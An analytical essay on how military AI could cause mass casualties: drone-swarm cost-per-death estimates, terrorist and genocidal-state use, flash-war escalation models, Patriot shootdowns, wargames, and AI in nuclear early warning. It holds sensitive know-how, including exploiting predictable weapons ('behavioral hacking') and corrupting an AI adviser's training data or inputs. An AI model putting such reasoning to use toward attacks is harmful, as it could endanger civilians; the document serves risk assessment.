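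Defences stop far more than 1.5% of today's drones. *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* states that 75% of drones never reach their targets, though it gives no source for the figure. During 2025, Ukraine's air force, which has an interest in reporting good results, generally said it stopped around four-fifths or more of the Shahed-type drones Russia sent. If one 500-dollar drone in five gets through and kills one person, each death costs 2,500 dollars. Defences this effective make mass killing several times more expensive, but not impossible.

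Neither rate applies directly to an attack on a city by autonomous drones. Jamming causes many of today's drone losses, but it doesn't affect a drone that needs no radio link. Shaheds are also large enough for radar to track, and they spend hours over defended territory. Small drones among buildings are harder to see and harder to shoot at without hitting residents. But interceptor drones are improving, and Ukraine has hung nets over miles of road, which lends some support to Scharre's remark about chicken wire.

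The most important factor is how much a defence can cover. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, and notes that people have far fewer options against nuclear, chemical or biological attack. But armies buy those systems to protect bases and front lines. A net over a supply road doesn't protect people in homes 50 kilometres away, and it has to be in place before the attack. Turchin thinks a country can protect only a small group of people very well, and only for a short time.

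Scharre therefore seems to have been right that defences exist and would improve, and his critics right that they would leave most civilians exposed at first. To kill a million people before defenders adapt, an attacker would have to send millions of drones almost at once, which makes delivering them even harder. Spreading the killing over years would require fewer drones at a time, but it would give survivors time to put up nets, build interceptors and attack the drone factories.

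### Turchin's conditions for a global catastrophe

Turchin sets four conditions for autonomous weapons to become a global catastrophic risk. General AI, able to match people across most tasks, must arrive later than narrower AI and better manufacturing. Drones must cost less than one dollar each. Defences must lag behind attack. The world's armed forces must treat drone swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians.

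Turchin's price condition is much stricter than a million deaths would require, because he asks whether drones could kill everybody, or nearly everybody. He assumes ten billion people and one 30-dollar drone for each, which comes to 300 billion dollars even if every drone succeeds and delivery is free. His spending limit is 100 billion dollars, so the price would have to fall to ten dollars, or lower if some drones failed. Killing one million people would take a ten-thousandth as many drones at the same success rate, and today's prices are low enough for that. Maas and colleagues nevertheless mention his one-dollar figure when they discuss how cheap drones would have to be for a global catastrophe as they define it.

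The condition about military posture applies better here. No government is known to have adopted a plan to kill civilians en masse with autonomous drones, and stockpiles built to destroy tanks and supply trucks would not be ideal for it. But a world war could change this posture, as the Second World War changed attitudes to bombing cities. Turchin concludes that drones alone are unlikely to threaten human existence but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war, alongside nuclear and biological weapons. It would be hard to tell how many deaths drones had added in such a war.

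### Could terrorists do it?

Russell and his co-authors were especially worried about terrorists. They argued that a state can already attack with thousands of tanks or aircraft, but a non-state group can reach that scale only with autonomous weapons. They cited an estimate that the Islamic State's 2015 budget was two billion dollars, which they thought would probably buy millions of weapons if a black market offered them. That sum would pay for five million deaths by Aguirre's figures, or 200,000 at 10,000 dollars a death. Both totals assume the group would spend its entire budget on these attacks.

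A group would have to acquire and store an enormous number of drones without any government noticing, which is probably a bigger obstacle than money. Maas and colleagues think a group is unlikely to manage this or to attack on a global scale. Even the Islamic State, which didn't need to hide its drones when it controlled the Iraqi city of Mosul, carried out only a little over 100 drone attacks in one month of the battle for the city, according to Kallenborn. In January 2018, 13 homemade drones attacked Russian bases in Syria. The Russian military said it had stopped them all without injuries. A rebel group claimed to have destroyed an expensive missile launcher, but Kallenborn found no independent confirmation.

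Scharre (2018), in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, expected more such attacks, on a larger scale and with more autonomy, but did not think non-state groups would reach the scale of mass destruction. In a passage that CNAS (2018) excerpts, he also described his disagreement with Russell's side as one about politics and sociology as much as engineering. Both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about whether governments would keep large numbers of weapons out of the wrong hands.

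So far, terrorists' behaviour fits Scharre's prediction. War on the Rocks' *Terrorist Groups, Artificial Intelligence, and Killer Drones* predicts that such groups will want autonomous weapons but notes that they have used massed drones only sparingly. A plausible reason, given by a commenter on *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, is that a group that simply wants to kill a crowd has easier methods. The commenter considers assassination a more likely use for drones. A terrorist drone attack could be horrific and still fall short of a million deaths by a factor of a thousand.

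This assessment would change if a state supplied the weapons, or if terrorists took control of a state's drones by hacking them. Maas and colleagues mention the second possibility, which would give the attackers drones that the state had already paid for and deployed. The number of people at risk would then depend on how many drones the state had connected to the same system.

### When a state attacks its own people

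Defences matter least when a government attacks people under its control. The victims have no air force, and the government can seize any protective equipment they have. It can also deliver the drones more easily because it already controls the roads and the airspace. The success rate might be closer to Aguirre's one in two than to one in ten. At one in two, killing a million people would take two million drones, fewer than half as many as Ukraine planned to buy in 2025.

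Kallenborn warns that swarms could appeal to genocidal governments, because signs of ethnicity are often visible and software might detect them. The software would make many mistakes, since people of different groups often look and dress alike, but a government bent on genocide might not care. If such a government attacked its own civilians outside a war, the laws of armed conflict would not apply, though Viveros Álvarez argues that the killing would still be a crime against humanity.

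The most important change might be that fewer people have to agree to kill. In the Future of Life Institute's *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), Scharre, the critic of *Slaughterbots*, calls this a very valid concern. He says one of the last checks on a dictator is that the security forces may refuse to fire on their fellow citizens. Autonomous weapons could remove that check. Security forces in parts of Eastern Europe refused to fire as communist rule collapsed, although Chinese troops did fire in Tiananmen Square in 1989.

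A strong reply is that governments have never needed advanced weapons for mass murder. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, many with machetes and clubs. A regime with that many willing killers gains little from drones, and it would be wrong to blame autonomous weapons for a genocide that would have happened without them.

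But well over 100,000 people took part in the Rwandan killings, and not every government that wants to commit mass murder can find so many. A government with two million autonomous drones would need far fewer people to maintain, program and launch them, and could choose those people for their loyalty, though some might still refuse. Maas and colleagues say that repression and genocide may be an exception to their sceptical conclusion and need more research. Genocide within one country falls outside their definition of a global catastrophe, but it is the most plausible way for autonomous weapons to kill a million people without first starting a larger war.

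## Could automated forces start or widen a war that nobody chose?

Machines could indirectly cause a million deaths by starting a war between great powers or drawing more countries into one. The usual fear is a flash war, fought too fast for people to stop. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises work by writers who expect AI to cause flash wars and inadvertent escalation.

Nobody has observed a flash war, so the evidence comes from stock markets, accidents with air-defence missiles, wargames and past crises. It suggests that automated forces could turn an accident into a battle within minutes, but that it would probably still take human decisions to turn the battle into a war.

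### How a flash war would unfold

Imagine two rival countries, North and South, that patrol a disputed strait with armed, uncrewed boats. Each government lets its boats fire in self-defence without human approval, because a boat might be sunk before approval arrived. One night a steering fault sends a northern boat towards a southern one at full speed. The southern boat's software classifies this as an attack and fires.

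Three other northern boats detect the shot. Their rule is to attack whatever has fired on their group, so they do. The southern boats share sensor data, and the rest of their patrol joins in. One southern boat hits a radar station on the northern shore that was guiding the northern boats, killing six technicians. The North's coastal missile batteries have standing orders to defend the station. They fire at every southern vessel in range, including a frigate with 150 people on board.

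All this takes four minutes, and duty officers on both sides are still trying to understand their screens. The two defence ministers hear of it after twenty minutes, and each knows for certain only that the other country has attacked. The boat with the steering fault has sunk. Engineers might reconstruct the sequence from sensor logs, but that could take days, and neither government would willingly show the other its targeting software. A telephone call may not help either, because a government that had planned the attack would also blame a malfunction. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes a similar point about the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow.

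Only the steering failed. Every weapon followed its owner's instructions, and the trouble came from how the two sets of instructions interacted. Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that commanders can tell people to defend themselves but not to start a war, and trust them to work out what that means. The boats' programmers had to turn the same idea into speeds and distances. Newer AI systems can follow vaguer instructions, and researchers have begun to test how language models behave in simulated crises.

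The story also depends on armed machines being in the strait before any fighting starts. As Scharre points out, nobody can send a Harpy on patrol, because it cannot return and launching it is already a decision to attack. A reusable drone can patrol for hours during a crisis. If it is allowed to choose its own targets, its owner may have handed it the decision to start the fighting.

### When does an exchange grow?

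A small model, with invented numbers, shows what the outcome depends on. Suppose each side answers with 1.2 times the force it has just met. If North opens with one unit of force, South answers with 1.2 and North with 1.44. A full round, in which each side responds once, therefore multiplies the force by 1.44, and ten rounds multiply it about 38-fold. In general:

force after n rounds = starting force × (North's multiple × South's multiple)ⁿ

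The table gives the force as a multiple of the starting force when both sides follow the same rule.

| Response to each unit of force (illustration) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1.21 | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 1.2 | 1.44 | 6.2 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 2.25 | 58 | 3,325 |

Whether the exchange grows depends on the response rule, which sets the force each side returns as a multiple of the force it meets. If both multiples are below 1.0, speed does little harm, because a fast exchange also dies out fast. Restraint by one side can be enough to stop the growth, since growth depends on the product of the two multiples. If North answers with 1.5 times the force it meets and South with 0.6 times, the product is 0.9 and the fighting fades. But South then has to take heavier blows than it returns, which few governments would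 accept for long.

How far the exchange grows depends on how many rounds happen before people can notice it, understand it and stop it. If each round takes a day, leaders have ten days to change the rule before the force has grown 38-fold. If each round takes a minute and leaders need ten minutes to act, all ten rounds will be over before they can change anything.

Distance would slow some exchanges. A missile that flies at 1,000 kilometres an hour takes six minutes to cover 100 kilometres. If the software on each side responds only to hits, a full round takes twelve minutes, so leaders who can act within ten minutes would interrupt the first round. Between boats five kilometres apart, a round takes 36 seconds, so sixteen rounds fit into the same ten minutes. But if the software attacks the launcher as soon as radar detects a launch, distance hardly slows the exchange. Shooting down the incoming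 missile does not continue the exchange, because it gives the other side no new attack to answer.

A real exchange of fire also ends when the weapons in range run out. Twenty boats with four missiles each can fire at most 80, whatever rule they follow. A flash war can therefore spread only as far as the automated forces and the data links between them reach.

Military competition tends to shorten the time each side takes to act and respond. Scharre quoted Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who asked how American forces would respond if a competitor's machines made worse decisions but made them faster. If American forces sped up too, both sides would have less time to think and neither would keep the advantage.

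### Predictable to the owner, unpredictable to the enemy

North would find it difficult to avoid all this by testing its boats until it knew exactly how they would behave, because of a dilemma described by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. An owner wants a weapon to be predictable, which favours simple, fixed rules. But when autonomous weapons fight one another, an enemy that can predict a weapon can also beat it. More flexible software is harder for the enemy to exploit but also harder for the owner to predict.

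Predictable weapons are also easy to trigger deliberately. Scharre uses the term "behavioral hacking" for exploiting a system's known behavior to make it do something its owner does not want. Anyone who learned that southern boats fire at whatever approaches above a certain speed could start the battle in the strait with a remote-controlled speedboat.

One partial solution to the dilemma is to let a weapon move unpredictably within fixed limits. A boat could dodge at random but never fire across a certain line. An enemy that discovered the line could shelter behind it, but armies already accept this kind of disadvantage when they restrict when their soldiers may shoot.

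Secrecy is harder to overcome, because South will not give North its software to test against. Scharre notes that competing trading firms have the same problem with one another's algorithms. North can learn how its boats behave against a simulated South, but it might take a real crisis to find out how the two systems behave together.

### Why copies fail together

Thousands of drones running the same software might all make the same mistake at the same moment, which is very unlikely with thousands of soldiers. Scharre gives the example of eight US Air Force F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Every aircraft had the same problem, which testers had missed.

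Suppose 1,000 drones each have a one per cent chance, on a given night, of mistaking fishing boats for warships. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will make the mistake each night. If the errors all have one cause, such as an unusual pattern of waves, no drone makes the mistake on 99 nights out of 100, and all 1,000 make it on the other night. The average is ten a night in both cases, but the second case is much more dangerous. A commander can apologise for ten errors, but an enemy attacked by 1,000 drones at once will reasonably assume that somebody ordered it.

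A fleet whose errors share one cause may go years without an incident, and its owner may mistake that record for proof that the software is safe.

### Two failures on the stock market

The term "flash war" echoes the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost nearly 10% within minutes. American regulators traced the crash to a trader who wanted to sell 75,000 share-index futures contracts. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the trader used a program that sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

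That response rule is flawed because high volume normally means plenty of buyers, but volume also rises when nervous traders pass the same contracts back and forth. The program would then sell faster into a falling market. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that prices stabilised after the exchange's computers paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. The program kept selling for more than five minutes afterwards.

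Not everyone accepts the regulators' account. In 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and an official said that his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders behind the crash. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined transaction records and found that high-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, traded as prices fell in much the same pattern as on the three previous days. If the prosecutors were right, the London trader had also exploited the predictable responses of other people's software.

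A software failure at the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012 is better evidence about human reaction time. Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which set off a defective old function that nobody had removed. According to the SEC (2013), the American stock-market regulator, the firm's system sent more than four million orders into the market in 45 minutes while processing just 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or about ten million a minute.

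Knight's staff were at work, the losses were the firm's own, and no enemy was trying to confuse them. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The model may therefore be optimistic in giving leaders ten minutes.

The comparison with markets may exaggerate how fast and how far fighting would spread, because orders to buy and sell need no flight time and trading programs do not try to punish one another. But it also understates how hard a war would be to reverse or stop. The contracts that fell in the flash crash recovered much of their value the same afternoon, whereas the loss of a frigate is permanent. Markets also have circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, and nobody has the authority to impose such a pause on two armies.

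### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the jet as friendly failed, as the military had seen happen in many exercises. The Patriot still needed a human operator's approval to fire, but the operator trusted the machine and approved the shot, which killed the Tornado's crew.

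A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar. Nobody was hurt. Of the incidents described here, this one most resembles the opening of the battle in the strait, because an automated system appeared to threaten an aircraft and provoked a real attack, even though both were on the same side.

Crews then kept their batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, one battery falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery to "ready" to prepare for an attack, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was in automatic mode. The battery fired at once, and its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

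These two mistakes made up 18% of the Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion. But they were a very small share of the chances to make one, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties near 60 batteries, creating possibly millions of encounters. Even rare errors become likely over enough encounters. If the chance of a wrongful shot is one in a million at each encounter, a million encounters give a 63% chance of at least one. Rival fleets of autonomous boats that met every night for years could have a similar number of encounters.

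Scharre regards the shootdowns as "normal accidents", a term from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents may be rare but are inevitable in the long run in complex systems where one failure leads quickly to the next. *Machine Failing* (2024) instead blames flaws in how armed forces acquire and develop software. It applies this theory to the Patriot and to the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. If this theory is right, better purchasing and development could prevent many of these accidents. Each theory seems to fit part of the Patriot's record. The military knew about the faulty identification system and could have fixed it, but investigators never established why the second missile flew towards the F/A-18.

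The operators failed to prevent either shootdown, but people stopped the Patriots from repeating the first mistake across the front. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous version, with nobody able to halt it, could have destroyed far more friendly aircraft. The episode is good evidence for the first step of a flash war, a wrongful shot by an automated weapon. It is much weaker evidence for the later steps, because Britain was never going to respond to the loss of the Tornado by attacking American forces.

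### What happened when people played it out

Wargames bear more directly on retaliation. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a game in which human players had AI and autonomous systems to use in a conventional conflict. The players could set how autonomous the systems were. In the game, the systems' speed led to inadvertent escalation.

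The players also changed the autonomy settings on purpose, to signal resolve and commitment. In a game of chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can force the other to swerve. A government that lets its weapons fire on their own makes a similar threat. But outsiders cannot see a software setting as they could a discarded steering wheel, so the government might take on all the danger of the threat without frightening anyone.

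RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that an opponent wants to calm things down. A captain may recognise that a ship which turns away and switches off its targeting radar is backing off, but software without a rule for this will go on treating the ship as a target. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, concludes more broadly that machines will have to deter humans and each other, a task the old methods of deterrence weren't designed for.

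RAND called its work exploratory, and its evidence on escalation comes from a single game. RAND ran no matching game without autonomous systems, so nobody knows how often the same players would have escalated anyway. Somebody also had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave. The game makes inadvertent escalation by fast machines more believable, but it doesn't show how likely such escalation is.

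*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) used the same kind of comparison and got a more reassuring result. The study divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed drone, and the other three learned that it was crewed and that all four people on board had died. The scenario was otherwise identical.

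All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, while none of the four teams that lost a drone did. The teams that lost a drone joked about sending Katunia a bill. An army colonel in the group that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." A survey of 158 American officers also found that they preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived.

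Seven teams is a very small sample, though the survey makes it less likely that the difference was due to chance. All the players and officers were American, and the teams planned a response to a fixed scenario with no live opponent. The restraint also had limits, as one team that lost a drone threatened to strike after any further attack and planned to escort the next drone with fighter jets. That would have put pilots back within range of the missiles.

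The two studies are compatible because they cover different moments. Lin-Greenberg tested what people do when they have half an hour to think after an enemy destroys a remotely piloted drone. In the model's terms, people who lose only a machine tend to use a low multiple. RAND's game concerned what fast systems may do before people have had time to think. Even if a government's ministers are patient, its automated boats could fire two shots for every one they receive.

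More incidents may also offset leaders' patience after each one. In a separate game, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drones because they expect little retaliation. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution* summarises the later version of the argument, that drones make confrontations more frequent but generally less intense. If drones tripled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each one led to war, the overall risk would still rise by about half.

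### Do wars start by accident?

The strongest reason to doubt that automated forces could start or widen a war nobody chose is that governments have been through many accidents and unauthorised attacks without going to war. In 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without permission from Moscow. In 1969, North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people, and the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Iran did not widen its conflict with the United States, and within weeks it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq.

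The same has been true of more recent incidents. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria but not Turkey. In 2019, Iran destroyed a $130 million American drone, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. Donald Trump said a person on board would have made "a big, big difference".

These incidents are not a random sample, but they have a common explanation. War is expensive and dangerous, so leaders who do not want one look for a way out, and an accident usually leaves them time to find it. Even the wars that people call accidental involved a long series of choices. In July 1937, a confused night-time clash broke out near Beijing after a Japanese soldier went missing. The soldier soon turned up and local commanders agreed a truce, but the clash grew into full-scale war between Japan and China because both governments then sent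 more troops.

The outbreak of the First World War is a more worrying precedent. Austria-Hungary also chose its war deliberately, declaring it on Serbia a month after the murder of the Austro-Hungarian heir. But Germany's war plan called for a rapid attack on France through Belgium, even though the quarrel had begun in the Balkans. Generals had written the plan years earlier, and it left almost no time for diplomacy once Russia began to mobilise. Automated forces would also act on plans that people wrote in advance, but within minutes instead of days, which makes them more likely to widen a war than to start one.

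In the Cuban case, President Kennedy's advisers had agreed, days before the spy plane was lost, to answer such a shootdown by attacking the missile site responsible. When it happened, Kennedy chose to wait. An automated system programmed with the advisers' rule would have attacked. The crises in the historical record gave people hours or days to reconsider, so that record is reassuring about automated forces only if they leave people as much time.

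*AI and Autonomy in War*, from the American research institute CNA, argues that common fears about autonomy ignore how armed forces use weapons, as one part of a larger process with many human decisions. It concludes that the commonly discussed dangers pose little real risk. That is a fair criticism of stories in which a single drone starts a world war. But CNA measured risk by civilian casualties and attacks on friendly forces, not by escalation between two armies. Its argument also assumes that the larger process stays in place, and armies may cut steps from it when they fear that the enemy is faster.

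A flash war would also be unlikely to kill a million people by itself. The battle in the strait might kill a few hundred before the boats ran out of missiles, and the two governments would then have to decide whether to keep fighting. Lin-Greenberg's results suggest that much would depend on who had died. If automated boats had sunk only other automated boats, the ministers could blame a software fault and end the fighting. If 150 sailors had died on a frigate, the ministers would face much more pressure to strike back, and they could deliberately continue a war after a first battle that nobody had chosen. They would be least able to wait if the radar station that the southern boat destroyed had also been part of the North's nuclear warning system.

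## How could military AI lead to nuclear war?

After losing part of their nuclear warning system in the battle in the strait, northern leaders would find it harder to tell whether a nuclear attack was coming. Maas and colleagues think the combination of AI and nuclear weapons has much more potential to cause a global catastrophe than drone swarms do.

Military AI could lead to nuclear war by misleading the people who decide whether to launch, or by making hidden missiles easier to track, so that a government fears losing its own if it waits to launch. These dangers are more likely than software ordering a launch itself, since no government appears to allow that and most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control.

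### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command systems differ between countries, and much about them is secret. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the American general John Shanahan describes functions that include monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing forces. In simplified form, a decision to retaliate while enemy missiles are still in the air has five steps.

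| Step | What happens | Where AI could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Satellites detect the hot exhaust of rising missiles, and radars later track the warheads | Software separates missile launches from fires, sunlight and other bright spots |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack | Software combines the sensor data and estimates how likely an attack is |
| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on possible responses | A decision-support system ranks the options or predicts the enemy's reaction |
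| Order | The leader decides | Software could make the decision alone |
| Transmission | A coded order reaches the crews, who launch | Software finds a working communications route or assigns targets to the remaining missiles |

Parts of this chain have been automatic for decades. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026), a person had to start the American emergency message ordering a launch, but its delivery to commanders was then automatic.

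An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If detection and assessment take six minutes, and sending the order and launching take another six, the leader and advisers have 18 minutes to decide. If the missile comes from a submarine near the coast and arrives in 12 minutes, they have no time to decide.

Leaders face this deadline only if they expect to lose their weapons in the attack. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines, so a prime minister could wait to see whether any warheads landed and still retaliate.

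### Six ways AI could raise the risk

Maas and colleagues describe six ways AI could make nuclear war more likely. The table adds the most obvious safeguard against each.

| Where AI has its effect | What could fail | What could catch the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The launch decision | Software orders a launch because of false data, or draws up a target list that nobody reviews | A person who must approve the launch and has time to refuse |
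| The pace of a conflict | Leaders rush a decision because they fear the enemy's AI is faster | Weapons that can survive an attack, so that leaders can wait |
| Supporting systems, such as power grids | A fault cuts off a radar or a command post, and officers mistake it for an attack | Backup power and separate communications lines |
| The information leaders rely on | Fabricated videos or messages convince a leader that an attack is near | Independent intelligence and direct contact with the other government |
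| Cyberattacks on nuclear command | An intruder fakes a warning or blocks an order | Isolated networks and backups that run different software |
| The balance between nuclear forces | A state believes that its enemy can find and destroy its weapons | Quieter submarines, decoys and more mobile launchers |

Some of these safeguards are weaker than they look. Isolating a network from the internet did not protect Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz from Stuxnet, an American and Israeli cyberattack. Direct contact between two governments may not help against what strategists call catalytic escalation, in which a third country sets them against each other with forged evidence.

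A wargame experiment suggests that cyberattacks on nuclear command would tempt real decision-makers. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report that many players who could exploit a weakness in an opponent's nuclear command did so. In one scenario, 11% to 21% of the groups with this ability also chose to launch a nuclear attack. The players included military officers and government officials, but they knew nobody would die.

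The best-known safeguard is requiring a person to approve any nuclear launch. How well this works depends on what that person knows and how willing they are to doubt a machine.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre. A siren went off and the word "Launch" flashed on a screen, according to a World Economic Forum article (2018). Oko, the Soviet satellite warning system, was reporting an American missile, and soon it reported four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. Its satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile exhaust.

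Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radars had not confirmed the launch.

A program that only looked for missile exhaust would have classified the signal as an attack, because the data matched its pattern. To do what Petrov did, it would have had to treat the satellite report as possibly wrong, wait for the radars, and assess whether a five-missile attack made sense. Waiting for the radars is easy to program, but assessing whether the attack makes sense is much harder because it depends on the enemy's intentions. A rule that dismissed small attacks would also be dangerous, since an enemy might begin with a few missiles aimed at command centres.

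Software cannot learn the answer from experience either, because there are no records of real nuclear attacks to train it on. As Horowitz points out, developers would have to use simulated attacks. The software would reflect its developers' guesses about how a nuclear war begins. A modern language model could probably repeat Petrov's reasoning given the same information, but Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* that models often change their answers when asked the same nuclear question again.

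The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system never misses a real attack but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If real attacks come on one night in 100,000, then 100,000 nights will include roughly 100 false alarms and one attack, so an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be one in 100 each night. 100,000 such nights would include 1,000 attacks and about 100 false alarms, so the same alarm would have a 91% chance of being real.

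Software can distort this starting estimate too. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Its bias contributed to a second scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during the NATO exercise Able Archer. An officer who had read VRYAN's output would have had more reason to believe a false satellite warning.

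Even if Petrov had reported the September alarm as an attack, it would have led to war only if his superiors and the political leadership had believed him and ordered retaliation. But they would have had only minutes to find the mistake, and they would have known less than he did about the system's faults.

### Could AI make warning more reliable?

Horowitz also sets out the case for AI in early warning. Software that detected a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think. In the earlier example, cutting detection and assessment from six minutes to three would give them three more minutes. Software could also reduce mistakes by tired or badly trained people, and better software might have identified the 1983 signal as sunlight on clouds.

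Fewer false alarms do not guarantee less danger, because officers may trust a better system more. The risk depends on both:

false alarms that officers believe = number of false alarms × share that officers believe

Suppose an old warning system gives one false alarm a year, and officers believe one in 100 of them, or about one a century. A new AI system gives only one false alarm every ten years, but officers trust it so much that they believe half of them, or about one every 20 years. The danger is now five times greater, even though the new system is more accurate. If officers had stayed as sceptical as before, they would believe a false alarm only about once in a thousand years.

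These numbers are invented, but experiments have found the same kind of misplaced trust. Horowitz cites studies by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when other, fully reliable information contradicted it. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made a similar mistake.

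Horowitz expects people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little after it disappoints them, and finally about as much as it deserves. Too little trust is also dangerous, because officers might ignore software that correctly identified a false alarm. Training can help, since his research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially likely to be overconfident.

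Training would help less against an enemy who deliberately deceives the software. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) reports that many experts at RAND workshops in 2017 worried that an adversary could hack even a very capable AI adviser, corrupt its training data or manipulate its inputs. Two sensors give less protection than they seem to if the same software interprets both.

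AI therefore seems most useful as an additional check on existing sensors and officers. The danger grows if a government uses it to justify removing the radars or people that could contradict it. Horowitz doubts that armed forces would hand early warning over to AI entirely, because they want weapons that work and stay under their control. That is a good reason to expect caution in peacetime, but a government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may accept a less reliable system to gain time.

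### The fear of losing the ability to retaliate

Nuclear-armed states protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, by hiding some missiles on submarines and moving others around on land by truck. If AI makes these missiles easier to find, states may feel pressure to launch them before an enemy can destroy them.

AI could combine drone video, satellite images and other data quickly enough to follow a missile truck. At sea, it could search the noise picked up by underwater sensors for a submarine passing through a narrow stretch of water, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. It could also help steer underwater drones that follow the submarine.

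Suppose a country has 20 missile trucks. The chance of destroying all of them is the chance of finding and destroying one, multiplied by itself 20 times, if success against each truck is independent of the others:

chance of destroying all = (chance of destroying one)²⁰

| Chance of destroying each truck (illustration) | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4 |
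| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

Even at 99%, the attacker has nearly a one in five chance of facing retaliation, which could destroy one of its cities, so a sensible attacker would need almost perfect tracking. But the owner of the trucks might panic at a much lower figure. At 90%, it can expect to lose 18 of its 20 trucks, and the enemy's missile defences might stop the missiles from the other two. In a crisis, it might launch first, prepare to launch as soon as it receives a warning, or let local commanders decide whether to launch. The last two choices make a false alarm far more dangerous.

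Geist and Lohn argue that the tracking is destabilising even if it does not work, as long as the other side believes it does. They also argue that a nearly effective system might be more dangerous than one that already works. The side with the trucks cannot test the enemy's software, so its generals would probably plan for the worst.

There are strong technical reasons to doubt that such tracking will work soon. A truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour for the 20 minutes a missile takes to arrive could be anywhere in an area of more than 550 square kilometres. Horowitz adds that an attacker would have to track all the trucks at once across a large country and pass their positions to its weapons, while the defender tried to hide them. Submarines are also hard to track, because small underwater drones have little power and communicating through seawater is difficult. He writes that even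 watching known choke points for submarines would take so many sensors that it would require advances in batteries and electronics as well as better AI.

Experts at the RAND workshops disagreed about whether AI could track and target an enemy's retaliatory forces. One group, mostly nuclear specialists, thought it could. Another, which included a prominent AI researcher, replied that defenders could fool the software with fake data. Decoys might reassure a government that trusts them, but the government could not be sure they had worked until the enemy attacked.

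Fear of losing second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, already shapes new weapons. In 2015, Russian television showed plans for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear warhead to the American coast. Geist and Lohn interpret the drone as a response to American missile defences and to American weapons that could destroy Russian missiles on the ground. It would need to navigate by itself because radio signals barely travel through water.

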